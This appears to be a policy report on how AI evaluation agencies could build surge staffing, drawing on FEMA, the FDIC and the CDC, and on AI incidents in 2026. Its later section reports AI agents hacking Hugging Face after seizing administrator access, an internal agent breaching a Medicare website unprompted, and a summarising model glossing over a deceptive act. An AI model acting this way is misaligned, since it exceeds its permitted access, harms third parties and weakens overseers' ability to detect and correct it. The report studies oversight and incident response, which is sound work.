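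These cases probably exaggerate how often standby plants fail, because auditors and congressional committees investigate disasters, and plants that start up smoothly get little attention. The vaccine programme's site in Holly Springs, North Carolina, may be one such plant. Its owner makes seasonal flu vaccine there every year. In 2024 the government ordered nearly five million doses of bird flu vaccine from the company, and no problems have been reported publicly. But that order was small, and the site has never had to deliver 50 million doses in four months.

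### Capacity mistaken for output

Production figures often make an expansion look faster than it was, usually because someone has reported a factory's capacity as its output. At the opening of Rheinmetall's Unterlüß plant, NATO's secretary general said that Europe's "annual capacity" to produce artillery ammunition had grown sixfold in two years. Ukrinform's headline, *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*, presented this as actual production. The UK Defence Journal reports that Rheinmetall's chief executive said the company had raised its shell output from about 70,000 a year to 1.1 million. The only delivery figure Großwald could find was for the small July shipment from Unterlüß. Rheinmetall has surely delivered many more shells from its older plants, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

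A figure for one stage of production can mislead in the same way. The US Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by the end of 2027, but without Mesquite the other plants are due to forge only 71,000 shell bodies a month. Output would then fall short of the Army's goal of 100,000, which Altman expects it to pass because of the filling and packing figure.

Histories written after a victory have a different bias. Readers remember Willow Run for building a bomber an hour, a rate it reached in its best months. Planners who copy that rate and forget the slow first 18 months will promise too much. The US Army War College complains that the Army tends to assume that "whatever it did in the past was what it meant to do". It says pride in winning the Second World War has hidden how badly much of the mobilisation went, and still distorts planning.

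An AI agency could mislead itself just as easily by counting the reservists on its list or the tests in its library, which are measures of capacity. Better measures would be how many assessments it finished last year, how long each took, and how many of its findings an outside examiner overturned.

### What an AI agency can keep ready

An evaluation agency can set up four things in advance, much as a factory buys tooling: secure computing, test suites, agreements for access to companies' models, and rooms approved for classified work. Each can take months to arrange. The agency can't lose them to resignations, as it can with staff, but it does need to use them regularly.

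Computing power is the simplest resource to reserve. The agency can keep enough for a crisis and lend it to researchers in quiet months, on condition that they give it up when asked, as HHS did with its vaccine plants. It should occasionally take the machines back for a full-scale assessment, because doing so may reveal practical problems. It can let ordinary tenants use its secure rooms on the same terms.

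Test suites go out of date, as the Fairey Battle did. A suite written for models that answer questions may run without errors on a model that works alone for hours, yet still measure the wrong thing. This is worse than the problem at Mesquite, where inspectors could see that the shell bodies were faulty. Running the suite on every important model would reveal some of these problems early, if someone experienced checks whether the results make sense.

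A signed access agreement is also only capacity. The agency can test one by requesting access to a model that nobody is worried about and timing how long its staff take to get a working connection with the safeguards switched off. If that takes three weeks, it is better to find out when nothing urgent is happening.

An agency cannot store judgement as it can equipment and written procedures. It should write its procedures down, but Emergent had procedures too, and its Bayview plant still had to bring in experienced people from another firm when things went wrong. So did Castle Bromwich, and both plants had modern equipment. Giving an agency more equipment may even worsen the shortage of people with judgement, just as forging more shells in Europe moved the bottleneck to explosives. With more computing, evaluators can produce more transcripts, but the same few people have to decide what the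 doubtful ones mean.

An educational order is probably the closest an agency can come to stockpiling judgement. The agency could pay a university group or a security firm to assess a model that its own staff have already assessed, then compare the findings. The outsiders would learn the tools and make their first mistakes on a model that no longer matters, and the agency would learn which of them to trust. If IFP is right that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, four people working for two months would cost about $230,000, not counting the firm's profit or the time permanent staff spend checking the work. Ten such orders a year would take almost a quarter of CAISI's $10 million allocation, so CAISI could probably afford two or three at its present size.

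## Civilian experts called up in emergencies

Several governments keep lists of skilled civilians they can call on in an emergency. Most of these people have other jobs and can refuse to come, which makes them a closer match for AI evaluators than soldiers. The most complete audits cover two American agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responds to hurricanes, fires and floods, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks.

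### FEMA's reservists

FEMA had about 23,600 staff in June 2024, but only about 5,100 were permanent, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*. Most of the rest had fixed-term contracts or were reservists, who work only when FEMA calls them. According to GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce*, reservists sign up for two years and must be ready to leave on 24 hours' notice. Software matches each request to a job title and first contacts the people who have waited longest since their last deployment. FEMA can dismiss reservists who turn down three requests in a year without a good reason.

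In 2017 three major hurricanes struck the United States and its territories within four weeks. At the peak FEMA had 14,684 people in the field, almost three times the previous year's peak, and about a third of them were reservists. But among staff who had marked themselves as available, 30 percent declined to deploy for Hurricane Harvey, 43 percent for Irma and 48 percent for Maria. FEMA officials blamed tiredness and the harsh conditions in Puerto Rico after Maria. Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, because only 18 percent declined when fires broke out in California that December. Officials told Reuters (2018) that about 500 reservists, one in twelve, never answered.

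Reservists also risked losing their regular jobs when they deployed, until Congress gave them legal protection in 2022. If an AI agency needs 40 extra staff and 43 percent of the people it asks decline, it needs about 70 people on its list.

FEMA's qualification records were a poor guide to what its employees could do. To become "qualified", an employee completes a list of tasks, and a trained colleague signs off each one. But in all 14 focus groups that covered the subject, staff told GAO about qualified colleagues who lacked the skills for their jobs. Managers in one field office had 20 qualified staff who couldn't do basic tasks, such as logging in to the programme's information system. Focus groups don't represent a whole workforce, but such consistent reports are hard to dismiss. FEMA's size is part of the problem, because a manager who requests staff by job title and doesn't know them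 can judge them only by their records. An agency with 40 reservists could let senior evaluators ask for people by name, which FEMA allows only in rare cases.

### When the reserve is already at work

FEMA began 2024 with 35 percent of its field workforce free to deploy. By June the figure was 17 percent, mainly because staff were still working on earlier disasters. That autumn, Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit within two weeks of each other. FEMA sent out 13,500 employees, the most in its history according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). On 1 November, only 4 percent of the field workforce was free to deploy, including nine of the 2,585 people whose job is to help survivors apply for aid.

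FEMA filled the gaps with employees such as grant managers, who don't normally work on disasters. They often had to pass applications to more experienced colleagues, which slowed those colleagues down, and by December about 500,000 applications were waiting. GAO does not estimate how much of this backlog came from inexperience rather than the number of survivors. But the model of 20 experts predicts the same problem when untrained newcomers arrive and nobody has set aside time to check their work.

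Recovery work continues long after a disaster. In 2025 FEMA expected to commit another $527 million to recovery from Hurricane Sandy, which struck in 2012. As this work accumulates, people hired for emergencies end up doing routine work. The same would happen to AI reservists who stayed on to supervise the models they had come to test. An agency could prevent this by giving every call-up a fixed end date and leaving ongoing oversight to permanent staff.

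Constant work also drives people away. FEMA had about 11,400 disaster staff at the start of the 2022 financial year, against a target of 17,670. Officials told GAO that handling the pandemic on top of the usual disasters had burned out many employees and led more of them to leave. Government Executive (2023) reports that one team, which pays for rebuilding public facilities, fell from full strength to 55 percent while the need for its staff grew by 130 percent. On those figures the team must have gained people, so rising demand explains its shortfall better than resignations do.

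FEMA's own rules also did some damage. In 2012 it required reservists to serve more days and moved many of them to less senior positions. Officials say many of the most experienced left as a result. FEMA has no reliable staff counts from before 2016 to confirm this, but it is plausible, because people who volunteer for hard work tend to resent a demotion.

### Borrowing staff from other agencies

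FEMA can call on the Surge Capacity Force when a disaster is too big for its own workforce. The force is made up of volunteers from elsewhere in the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, and from other federal agencies. They serve for up to 45 days. Their home agencies keep paying their salaries, and FEMA covers overtime and travel.

The DHS inspector general's audit *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force* (2020) describes two volunteer lists used for the 2017 hurricanes, one prepared in advance and the other put together in a hurry. FEMA already had a roster of DHS volunteers, which was updated every quarter. The first 200 or so began training within days of Harvey and were due in the field that week. FEMA cancelled other courses at its training centre in Alabama to make room for them.

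FEMA had no roster or contacts for agencies outside DHS, and many officials at those agencies had never heard of the force. Thirteen days after the force opened to these agencies, 906 of their staff had registered but only 239 were in the field (Giaritelli, 2017, *DHS has deployed 239 federal volunteers to help FEMA in hurricane-affected regions*). FEMA dropped the training requirement to deploy volunteers faster.

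In the end 2,740 volunteers from DHS and 1,323 from other federal agencies served. Besides having a roster, the DHS staff answered to the same Secretary as FEMA. The other agencies had made no such preparations, but they still supplied their first volunteers within two weeks because these people were already on the government's payroll. Federal hiring takes months. CAISI could probably borrow cleared scientists from the Energy Department's laboratories faster than it could hire anyone, provided both sides had agreed on the names beforehand. Nobody knows how useful FEMA's volunteers were, because the agency judged success only by whether it had sent as many people as its teams asked for.

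Offices that lend staff also want their costs reimbursed. In 2021 DHS sought volunteers to help Afghan evacuees at American military bases, but it could not reimburse the lending offices for travel and overtime. Some offices were reluctant to cover these costs, and DHS did not fill all the posts, according to HSToday, a trade site that summarised DHS OIG's *DHS Did Not Adequately or Efficiently Deploy Its Employees* (2022).

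Staff cuts have since hit both FEMA and the agencies that lend it staff. The Surge Capacity Force sent about 1,290 people to Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. FEMA expected to have 600 available in 2025 and about 240 in 2026. It had hoped these volunteers would help replace the more than 4,300 employees it lost in the 2025 fiscal year, about 17 percent of its workforce.

The US Army Corps of Engineers comes closest to a pure cadre. It has about 15 full-time disaster-response staff, and adds outside contractors and volunteers from elsewhere in the Corps. In April 2025 it had more than 1,030 people in the field. The volunteers belong to standing teams that each train for one task, such as clearing debris or setting up emergency power. Their ordinary work probably keeps many of their skills fresh. The system works less well for requests that fit none of the teams, which are becoming more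 common and take extra staff. After a capability jump, much of an AI evaluator's work would also fall outside the tasks that standing teams had trained for.

### How the FDIC shrank and grew

When a bank fails, the FDIC takes control and sells it at once or runs it until a buyer appears. This work, called resolution, comes in waves. The FDIC had 5,989 people doing it in 1993, after a long run of failures, and 451 at the end of 2001. A few weeks later, a modest-sized bank with many branches failed, and resolving it took 128 of them.

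The FDIC inspector general's *Evaluation of the FDIC's Corporate Readiness Plan* (2002) describes how the agency planned to make up the difference with borrowed staff. The FDIC would train its examiners, who inspect working banks, to help with failed ones. In a crisis, they would transfer for up to 90 days while contractors got ready. Agreeing terms with contractors in advance saved time. The FDIC placed two orders under such agreements in four days each, while separate contracts took 12 to 31 days. Officials also had to contact one group of firms every quarter to check that their key people still worked there and were available.

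The inspector general judged the plan reasonable, but examiners are busiest when banks are failing. About 500 banks failed in the crisis that began in 2007, and the crisis occupied "every bank supervision resource available", according to the FDIC's *Crisis and Response*. The FDIC needed more examiners itself and had none to lend. It had 2,237 authorised posts for its main type of examiner at the peak in 2011, and planned to cut them to 1,966 in 2013, according to American Banker's *FDIC Budget Slowly Returning to Pre-Crisis Levels*.

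So the FDIC had to expand its resolution division, which grew from 227 people in 2008 to more than 2,100 in 2010, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government. Managers brought back retirees, accepted a plain résumé for some jobs and opened three offices near failing banks. Each office hired hundreds of people in six months. By 2011, 80 percent of the division's staff were on fixed-term contracts, which made it easy to shrink the division again.

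A civilian expert body can therefore grow ninefold, but this one took two years to do so. The crisis probably helped, because it put many bankers and property specialists out of work. A capability jump would instead make AI experts harder to hire.

Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the crisis, said afterwards that the FDIC should never again cut staff so deeply that it lacked a "skeleton crew" for the next one. The agency planned more than 100 new permanent posts in the division, according to American Banker's *FDIC Aims to Stay Focused as It Moves Beyond Crisis*.

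### One day's notice in March 2023

FDIC planners expected a large bank to fail slowly, leaving them up to 90 days for final preparations. They got one day for Silicon Valley Bank, two for Signature Bank and four for First Republic, according to FDIC OIG's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024). These were three of the four largest bank failures in American history. Silicon Valley Bank had been on the FDIC's watch list for 323 days but had never reached the next stage of preparation.

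The FDIC had created a division for large banks in 2019, but the branch that was supposed to lead a resolution had 28 of its 97 posts vacant. Its step-by-step guides were six months old and still contained 35 gaps that its staff had marked as critical. Some people were unsure who was in charge of the response, and the division's computing staff didn't know how best to help. The division shared the work with the older resolution division, and the work strained relations between them.

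Depositors lost nothing, though, and the FDIC sold all three banks within weeks. Several parts of the response that went well had been prepared in advance, such as legal templates for creating a temporary bank and a programme for finding executives to run it. The FDIC also gave thousands of bank employees incentives to stay and relied on the failed banks' own technical staff and systems, which it could do because it now controlled the banks. AI evaluators have no such power over a company whose model they are testing, so its engineers still answer to the company.

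The FDIC then aimed to at least halve the vacancies in its large-bank division during 2023, but they rose from 55 to 84. In 2025 both resolution divisions lost more than a fifth of their staff, and 28 percent of those left in the older one could retire in 2026, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The government was cutting staff almost everywhere that year, so the FDIC had not simply forgotten Bair's advice, but the memory of the bank failures two years earlier was not enough to protect the staff who had handled them.

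### Training a new class every year

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a better way to keep responders ready through quiet years. Since 1951 it has run the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which takes in several dozen doctors, veterinarians, nurses and scientists each year for two-year posts. After a short course, they learn by investigating real outbreaks under experienced supervisors, and the CDC can send them out at very short notice. Between epidemics, they investigate outbreaks of food poisoning and measles. More than 4,000 people have been through the programme, and many now work in state and local health departments.

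The CDC is always training new fellows, so it stays practised at training, the skill that a cadre needs most. A similar fellowship at CAISI with ten places a year would produce 50 former evaluators in five years, compared with perhaps 20 from ordinary turnover. At IFP's estimate for a technical employee, two classes at a time would cost $7 million a year, most of CAISI's present allocation, although the fellows would be doing useful work for most of that time.

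The programme's graduates have no duty to come back. In a pandemic, most are also needed where they are, often running the local response. An annual intake also does not protect a programme from politics. In October 2025, the government sent dismissal notices to dozens of the current officers, then withdrew the notices within about a day.

### The same people on several lists

Cyber reserves show most clearly how several organisations can count on the same person in an emergency. Estonia created a volunteer cyber unit after attacks in 2007 disrupted its banks, ministries and news sites. Its members are mostly computer specialists with full-time jobs who train in their spare time and can help in a national emergency. Many work for likely targets of an attack, so their employers will need them at the same time as the state. Estonia can accept this because an engineer who stays at work to defend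 a bank is still defending the country. The conflict is more serious for a reserve of AI safety experts, because a researcher who stays at work in an AI company is not providing an independent evaluation.

The European Union instead pays private firms in advance to be ready for large cyberattacks, through a Cybersecurity Reserve that its cybersecurity agency runs with €36 million over three years. If no attack comes, governments can use the prepaid hours for preparation, such as testing their own systems. An AI agency could make similar good use of quiet years by spending unused retainer hours on practice assessments. But the firms also have private clients who will need help during a widespread attack, and the reserve is too new for anyone to know whom the firms would help first.

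Emergency medical staffing has a similar problem. The US health department sent more than 4,800 full-time and on-call staff to the 2017 hurricanes, and auditors still found its staffing inadequate, according to Government Executive's *HHS Lacked Adequate Staffing in 2017 Hurricane Responses, Watchdog Finds* (2019). Many of the on-call staff have regular jobs in hospitals. A hospital in Ohio can spare a nurse for a hurricane in Florida, but probably not for a pandemic. Capability jumps are more like pandemics because they keep the whole field busy at once.

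The Institute for Law & AI warns that agencies could compete for the same few experts in a crisis because they have no up-to-date shared information. If CAISI, the Energy Department and a cyber agency each list 40 reservists, the lists could contain anywhere from 40 to 120 different people. Quarterly calls like those the FDIC makes to contractors would identify reservists who had changed jobs, but not those who had committed to another organisation. It would be better to ask each reservist which other lists they are on, and to have them and their employer agree in writing which organisation has first claim on them.

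### How long a qualification should last

All these bodies use methods that change slowly, an advantage that AI evaluators lack. Someone who had closed a bank in 1992 could still be useful in 2009, so the FDIC's retirees were worth recalling. Outbreak investigators still begin by defining a case and counting who fell ill. The disaster volunteers needed even less experience, since many could learn a simple role in a few days.

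An AI evaluator's knowledge goes out of date much faster than a disaster worker's. With a new generation of models every four months, an AI agency that copied FEMA's two-year appointments would have people on its list who had last practised six generations earlier. It would do better to let each qualification lapse after a year unless the holder has worked on a real assessment in that time. The list would be shorter, but the agency would have recent evidence that each person on it could do the job.

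## What happened when AI capabilities jumped in 2026

The United States had no reserve of AI experts to call up in 2026, so events that year cannot show how well one would have worked. Dated records do show where the time went in three alarming cases: the spring release of two models with unusual skill at cyberattack, a July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and an earlier breach of an Australian government website that stayed secret for months. In each case, people lost much of the time waiting for permission or information, which extra evaluators could not have supplied.

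### The spring release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so governments did not have to detect the jump in capabilities themselves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same spring, performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

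UK AISI was well placed to check the claim. It had early access to Mythos Preview and had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare the model with older ones on equal terms, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out.

AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the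 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview failed on another simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. The institute's evaluators noticed that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems. A newcomer looking only at the score might have reported that it could not. The evaluators also warned that their networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that they could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

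The tests did not stay useful for long. In mid-May, five weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had ever completed Cooling Tower before. AISI had already written that undefended networks would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and it planned harder ones with active monitoring and live responses to attacks. IFP's expectation that a finished test can run for many years fits cyber tests poorly, because the evaluators had to start designing replacements while they were still testing the model that had made the old ones too easy.

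AISI's account doesn't give the number of people who did the assessment or how many days it took, so nobody can say how much staff size mattered. Early access and ready-made tests probably mattered at least as much.

According to IFP, the White House hastily formed a task force of several agencies in the days after the release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Only some agencies had access to the new models. CISA, the cyber-defence agency, was still waiting for Mythos weeks later.

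CAISI's part in this is harder to judge. It lost its new director in April and had stopped publishing its research by November, though it may have tested both models in private. Still, a larger CAISI would not have given CISA access, which required an agreement between Anthropic and the government and someone with the authority to decide which agencies got access first.

The lack of access may have done less harm than it seems. The Australian government told its agencies to fix long-neglected security basics first, and that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This advice is sensible for a department protecting its own computers, but less convincing for CISA, which has to tell power companies and hospitals what attackers can now do. Without access,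 CISA would have to rely on Anthropic for that information.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the break-in at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face estimated that the campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half, according to Dubach's summary on a personal blog. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

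OpenAI had a warning of sorts on 4 July, when its agents overloaded an internal software store and it stopped working. The company's security staff investigated, paused a number of evaluations and found that agents had been able to gain administrator access. They replaced the store on 6 July and allowed experiments to restart the next day. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems four days after that. The warning is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI did act on the outage, but it treated it as a flaw in one system when the agents' behaviour was the larger problem. An experienced outsider might have asked why the agents sought administrator access, but nobody invited one until the attack was over.

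OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 29 July it also agreed to an outside inquiry into the agents' behaviour, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, four weeks later.

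This is very fast for an inquiry of its size. It helped that METR had already published a general outline for investigating such incidents, and six of the seven questions it agreed with OpenAI closely resembled questions in the outline. METR had also studied many smaller cases, including dozens of incidents at the major AI companies described in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

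The inquiry used very little labour but a lot of computing. Three people spent six days on site, and those 18 person-days would cost about $27,000 at IFP's estimate for a technical employee. If all three had worked full-time on the inquiry for all four weeks, their labour would have cost about $90,000. They used roughly $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free.

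The investigators needed the computing because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments in which AI companies measure text, and a million of them is around 750,000 words, or 50 hours of steady reading. Even if every transcript had been only a million tokens long, reading them all would have taken 65,000 hours, or more than nine months for forty reservists working full time. People can skim, and much of the text was probably computer output that nobody needs to read closely. But fillers who can help with transcripts of a few hundred pages would still have gotten through very little of this text.

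So the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR says the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without this help, but that the copies showed poor judgement. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one copy described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. More people would have helped if they were experienced enough to doubt a fluent summary and check it against the transcript.

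Several other limits would have applied even to a larger team. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, some of them duplicates, for the last visit. It also raised their rate limit on its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and removed safety filters that had at first interfered with their work.

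The investigators could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. Their agreement also excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems in the days after 13 July.

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that the inquiry was not independent, because OpenAI could remove confidential material and decide whether to invite METR again. METR concedes that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. For anyone planning a reserve, the complaint about scope seems stronger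 than the one about team size, because a government can hire more investigators but cannot send them where the company has not agreed to let them go.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian case has the fullest timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order. Early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes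 the breach as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent getting into a government website without a human instruction.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Security staff found the email nearly 36 hours later in their daily check of the inbox. They began to verify it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

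News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and OpenAI didn't send its email until 83 of those days had passed. The AI Safety Institute could have done nothing during those 83 days, however many evaluators it employed. Staff shortages also had little to do with the delay within Australia. Services Australia has a security centre that is staffed around the clock, but the email went to an inbox that people checked once a day.

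*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been affected and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late notice. Australian agencies are also slow to report their own breaches. Auditors found that Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018 and 2025 and took 50 days or more to report 71 percent of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it. A legal duty to report may therefore not be enough without a short deadline and a penalty.

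The government then ordered a rapid review by several agencies, including its AI Safety Institute, and in November accepted all 18 recommendations without publishing the findings. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date.

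Albanese was firmer in public, where he promised compulsory breach reporting, independent checks of frontier models and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Legislation should follow in 2027. The independent checks would increase demand for evaluators, and Australia would recruit from the same small pool as Britain and the United States.

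### Which delays more staff would have shortened

The table sorts the main delays of 2026 by cause. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can test how the year would have gone with a bigger team.

| Delay | Length | Main cause | Would more evaluators have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA waits for access to Mythos | weeks | access | no |
| White House forms a task force | days, after a year of warnings | authority | no |
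| METR's inquiry begins after the attack ends | 16 days | access | no |
| METR publishes its report | 28 days | amount of text, access to data | partly |
| OpenAI finds the Medicare breach | up to 54 days | weak monitoring | perhaps, inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI tells Australia | at least 29 days | notice | no |
| News reaches the prime minister's office | 9 days | notice within government | slightly |

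On this evidence, a government that wanted a faster response in 2026 should have started by agreeing in advance which agencies would get a new model and on what day, how soon a company must report an incident, and whom the company should call. Such agreements cost little compared with salaries. Without them, reserve staff would mostly have waited alongside the permanent staff for models and incident reports.

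The table is seriously biased, though, because late emails and missing logins leave dated records that journalists and senators can find, while staff shortages usually leave none. If AISI skipped a biology test in April because its staff were busy with cyber ranges, or if CAISI never opened a Chinese model worth examining, no document would record the omission. Published cases will therefore tend to make access look like the main problem and staffing a minor one. The evaluating bodies could correct this by publishing a list of the assessments they wanted to do but did not.

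There are also only three cases, and they are similar. All concern cyberattacks, where tests give fairly clear results, and two concern the same company in the same summer. Assessing a jump in biological capabilities would require laboratory specialists and slower experiments, so a staff shortage might be the first problem.

### How often the work comes

A cadre suits work that comes in occasional peaks. Whether 2026 looked like that depends on what one counts.

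Companies released models almost continuously. Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least four major models between April and August: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If each of the example agency's five teams of four experts needs three weeks to assess a model, the agency can finish ten assessments in seven weeks. If three companies released models at Google's pace, the agency would have twelve to assess in that time and would fall behind even without a capability jump.

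But few releases need a full assessment. Mythos 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview and was only modestly better on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. For a model like that, a quick run through the existing tests might be enough, and staff could reserve the full three weeks for a model that does something new.

Real jumps seem to have been much rarer. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber ability of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The earlier estimate implies nearly a threefold rise over a year, and the later one nearly a sixfold rise. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a one-off or the start of a steeper trend. AISI, a government institute, measured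 the change with its own tests, which weakens the case of some sceptics who have accused Anthropic of exaggerating. They point out that GPT-5.5 did as well with less fuss, but two companies reaching the same level within weeks of each other is a poor argument that nothing had changed.

The jump also seems to have been confined to certain skills. In a later report on the automation of AI research, IFP notes that Epoch AI's broad measurements showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities as of August, although Anthropic's measurements put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. If Epoch AI is right, an agency needed more cyber specialists in April, and adding forty general evaluators would have been an inefficient way to get them. An agency should probably divide its reserve list by subject and include more people than any one jump would require.

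Some of the most worrying incidents had no connection with a release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the agent in the Medicare breach was also internal. An agency that planned its year around launch dates would not have been watching for either incident. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour safety review before using it widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute concludes that testing before release cannot be the main means of control. Monitoring models in use is ongoing work for permanent staff, and temporary staff who leave after four months are badly suited to it.

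In the running example, a reserve of forty would have been far cheaper in 2026 than forty permanent staff if only the spring release counts as a peak. If the July attack and the busy autumn also count, permanent staff would have been slightly cheaper. The more natural reading is that the ordinary workload had become too large for a body of CAISI's size, and that one real peak came on top of it. This reading favours a larger permanent core than CAISI has now, plus a reserve of specialists.

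Both options would fail in the most extreme future that IFP considers, in which automated research produces jumps as large as Mythos weekly or even daily. At least two jumps would happen during a former evaluator's half-month refresher, and a model would be out of date before anyone finished testing it. In that case, IFP proposes slowing the riskiest research.

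## Bringing outside AI experts into government quickly

Early access to a new model helps only if someone is free to test it, and most people who could do so work outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by O'Brien and colleagues in November 2025, is the most detailed study of how the United States could borrow them quickly. Its six authors come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI, and Cambridge ERA, a British fellowship programme.

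They interviewed current and former officials, consulted AI security experts outside government and searched public records to find out where the expertise is. They also asked practitioners to suggest crises and chose seven that could plausibly happen within two to five years, such as the theft of a model that can help design pathogens. Then they compared the fastest legal routes into government by whom an agency could hire, how long it would take, who would pay, what work the person could do and which conflict-of-interest rules applied.

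The study's legal analysis is stronger than its survey of talent because anyone can check the regulations. The study does not name the people it quotes, and it could draw only on officials willing to talk. AI companies rarely disclose how many security experts they employ, so the Institute for Law & AI and its co-authors call any map of outside talent a "best-guess approximation". The government also has no full list of its own cleared AI specialists. The study covers only US citizens. It concerns crises already under way, so it largely leaves out the testing that follows a capability jump.

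### Three legal routes

Ordinary federal hiring requires an agency to advertise a post and rank the applicants. Three routes avoid most of that work.

| Route | Who can come | Main restriction | Usual time to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | nobody from a for-profit company | three to six months, sometimes a year |
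| Expert or consultant appointment | people from any employer | no work that regular staff already do | possibly fast, but internal reviews can slow it |
| Schedule A, for a "critical hiring need" | people from any employer | 60 days in any 12 months | weeks or months |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows the most flexibility on pay, since the agency and the lending institution can split the salary in any proportion they agree on. But it excludes independent researchers and the companies that employ most of the experts, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic.

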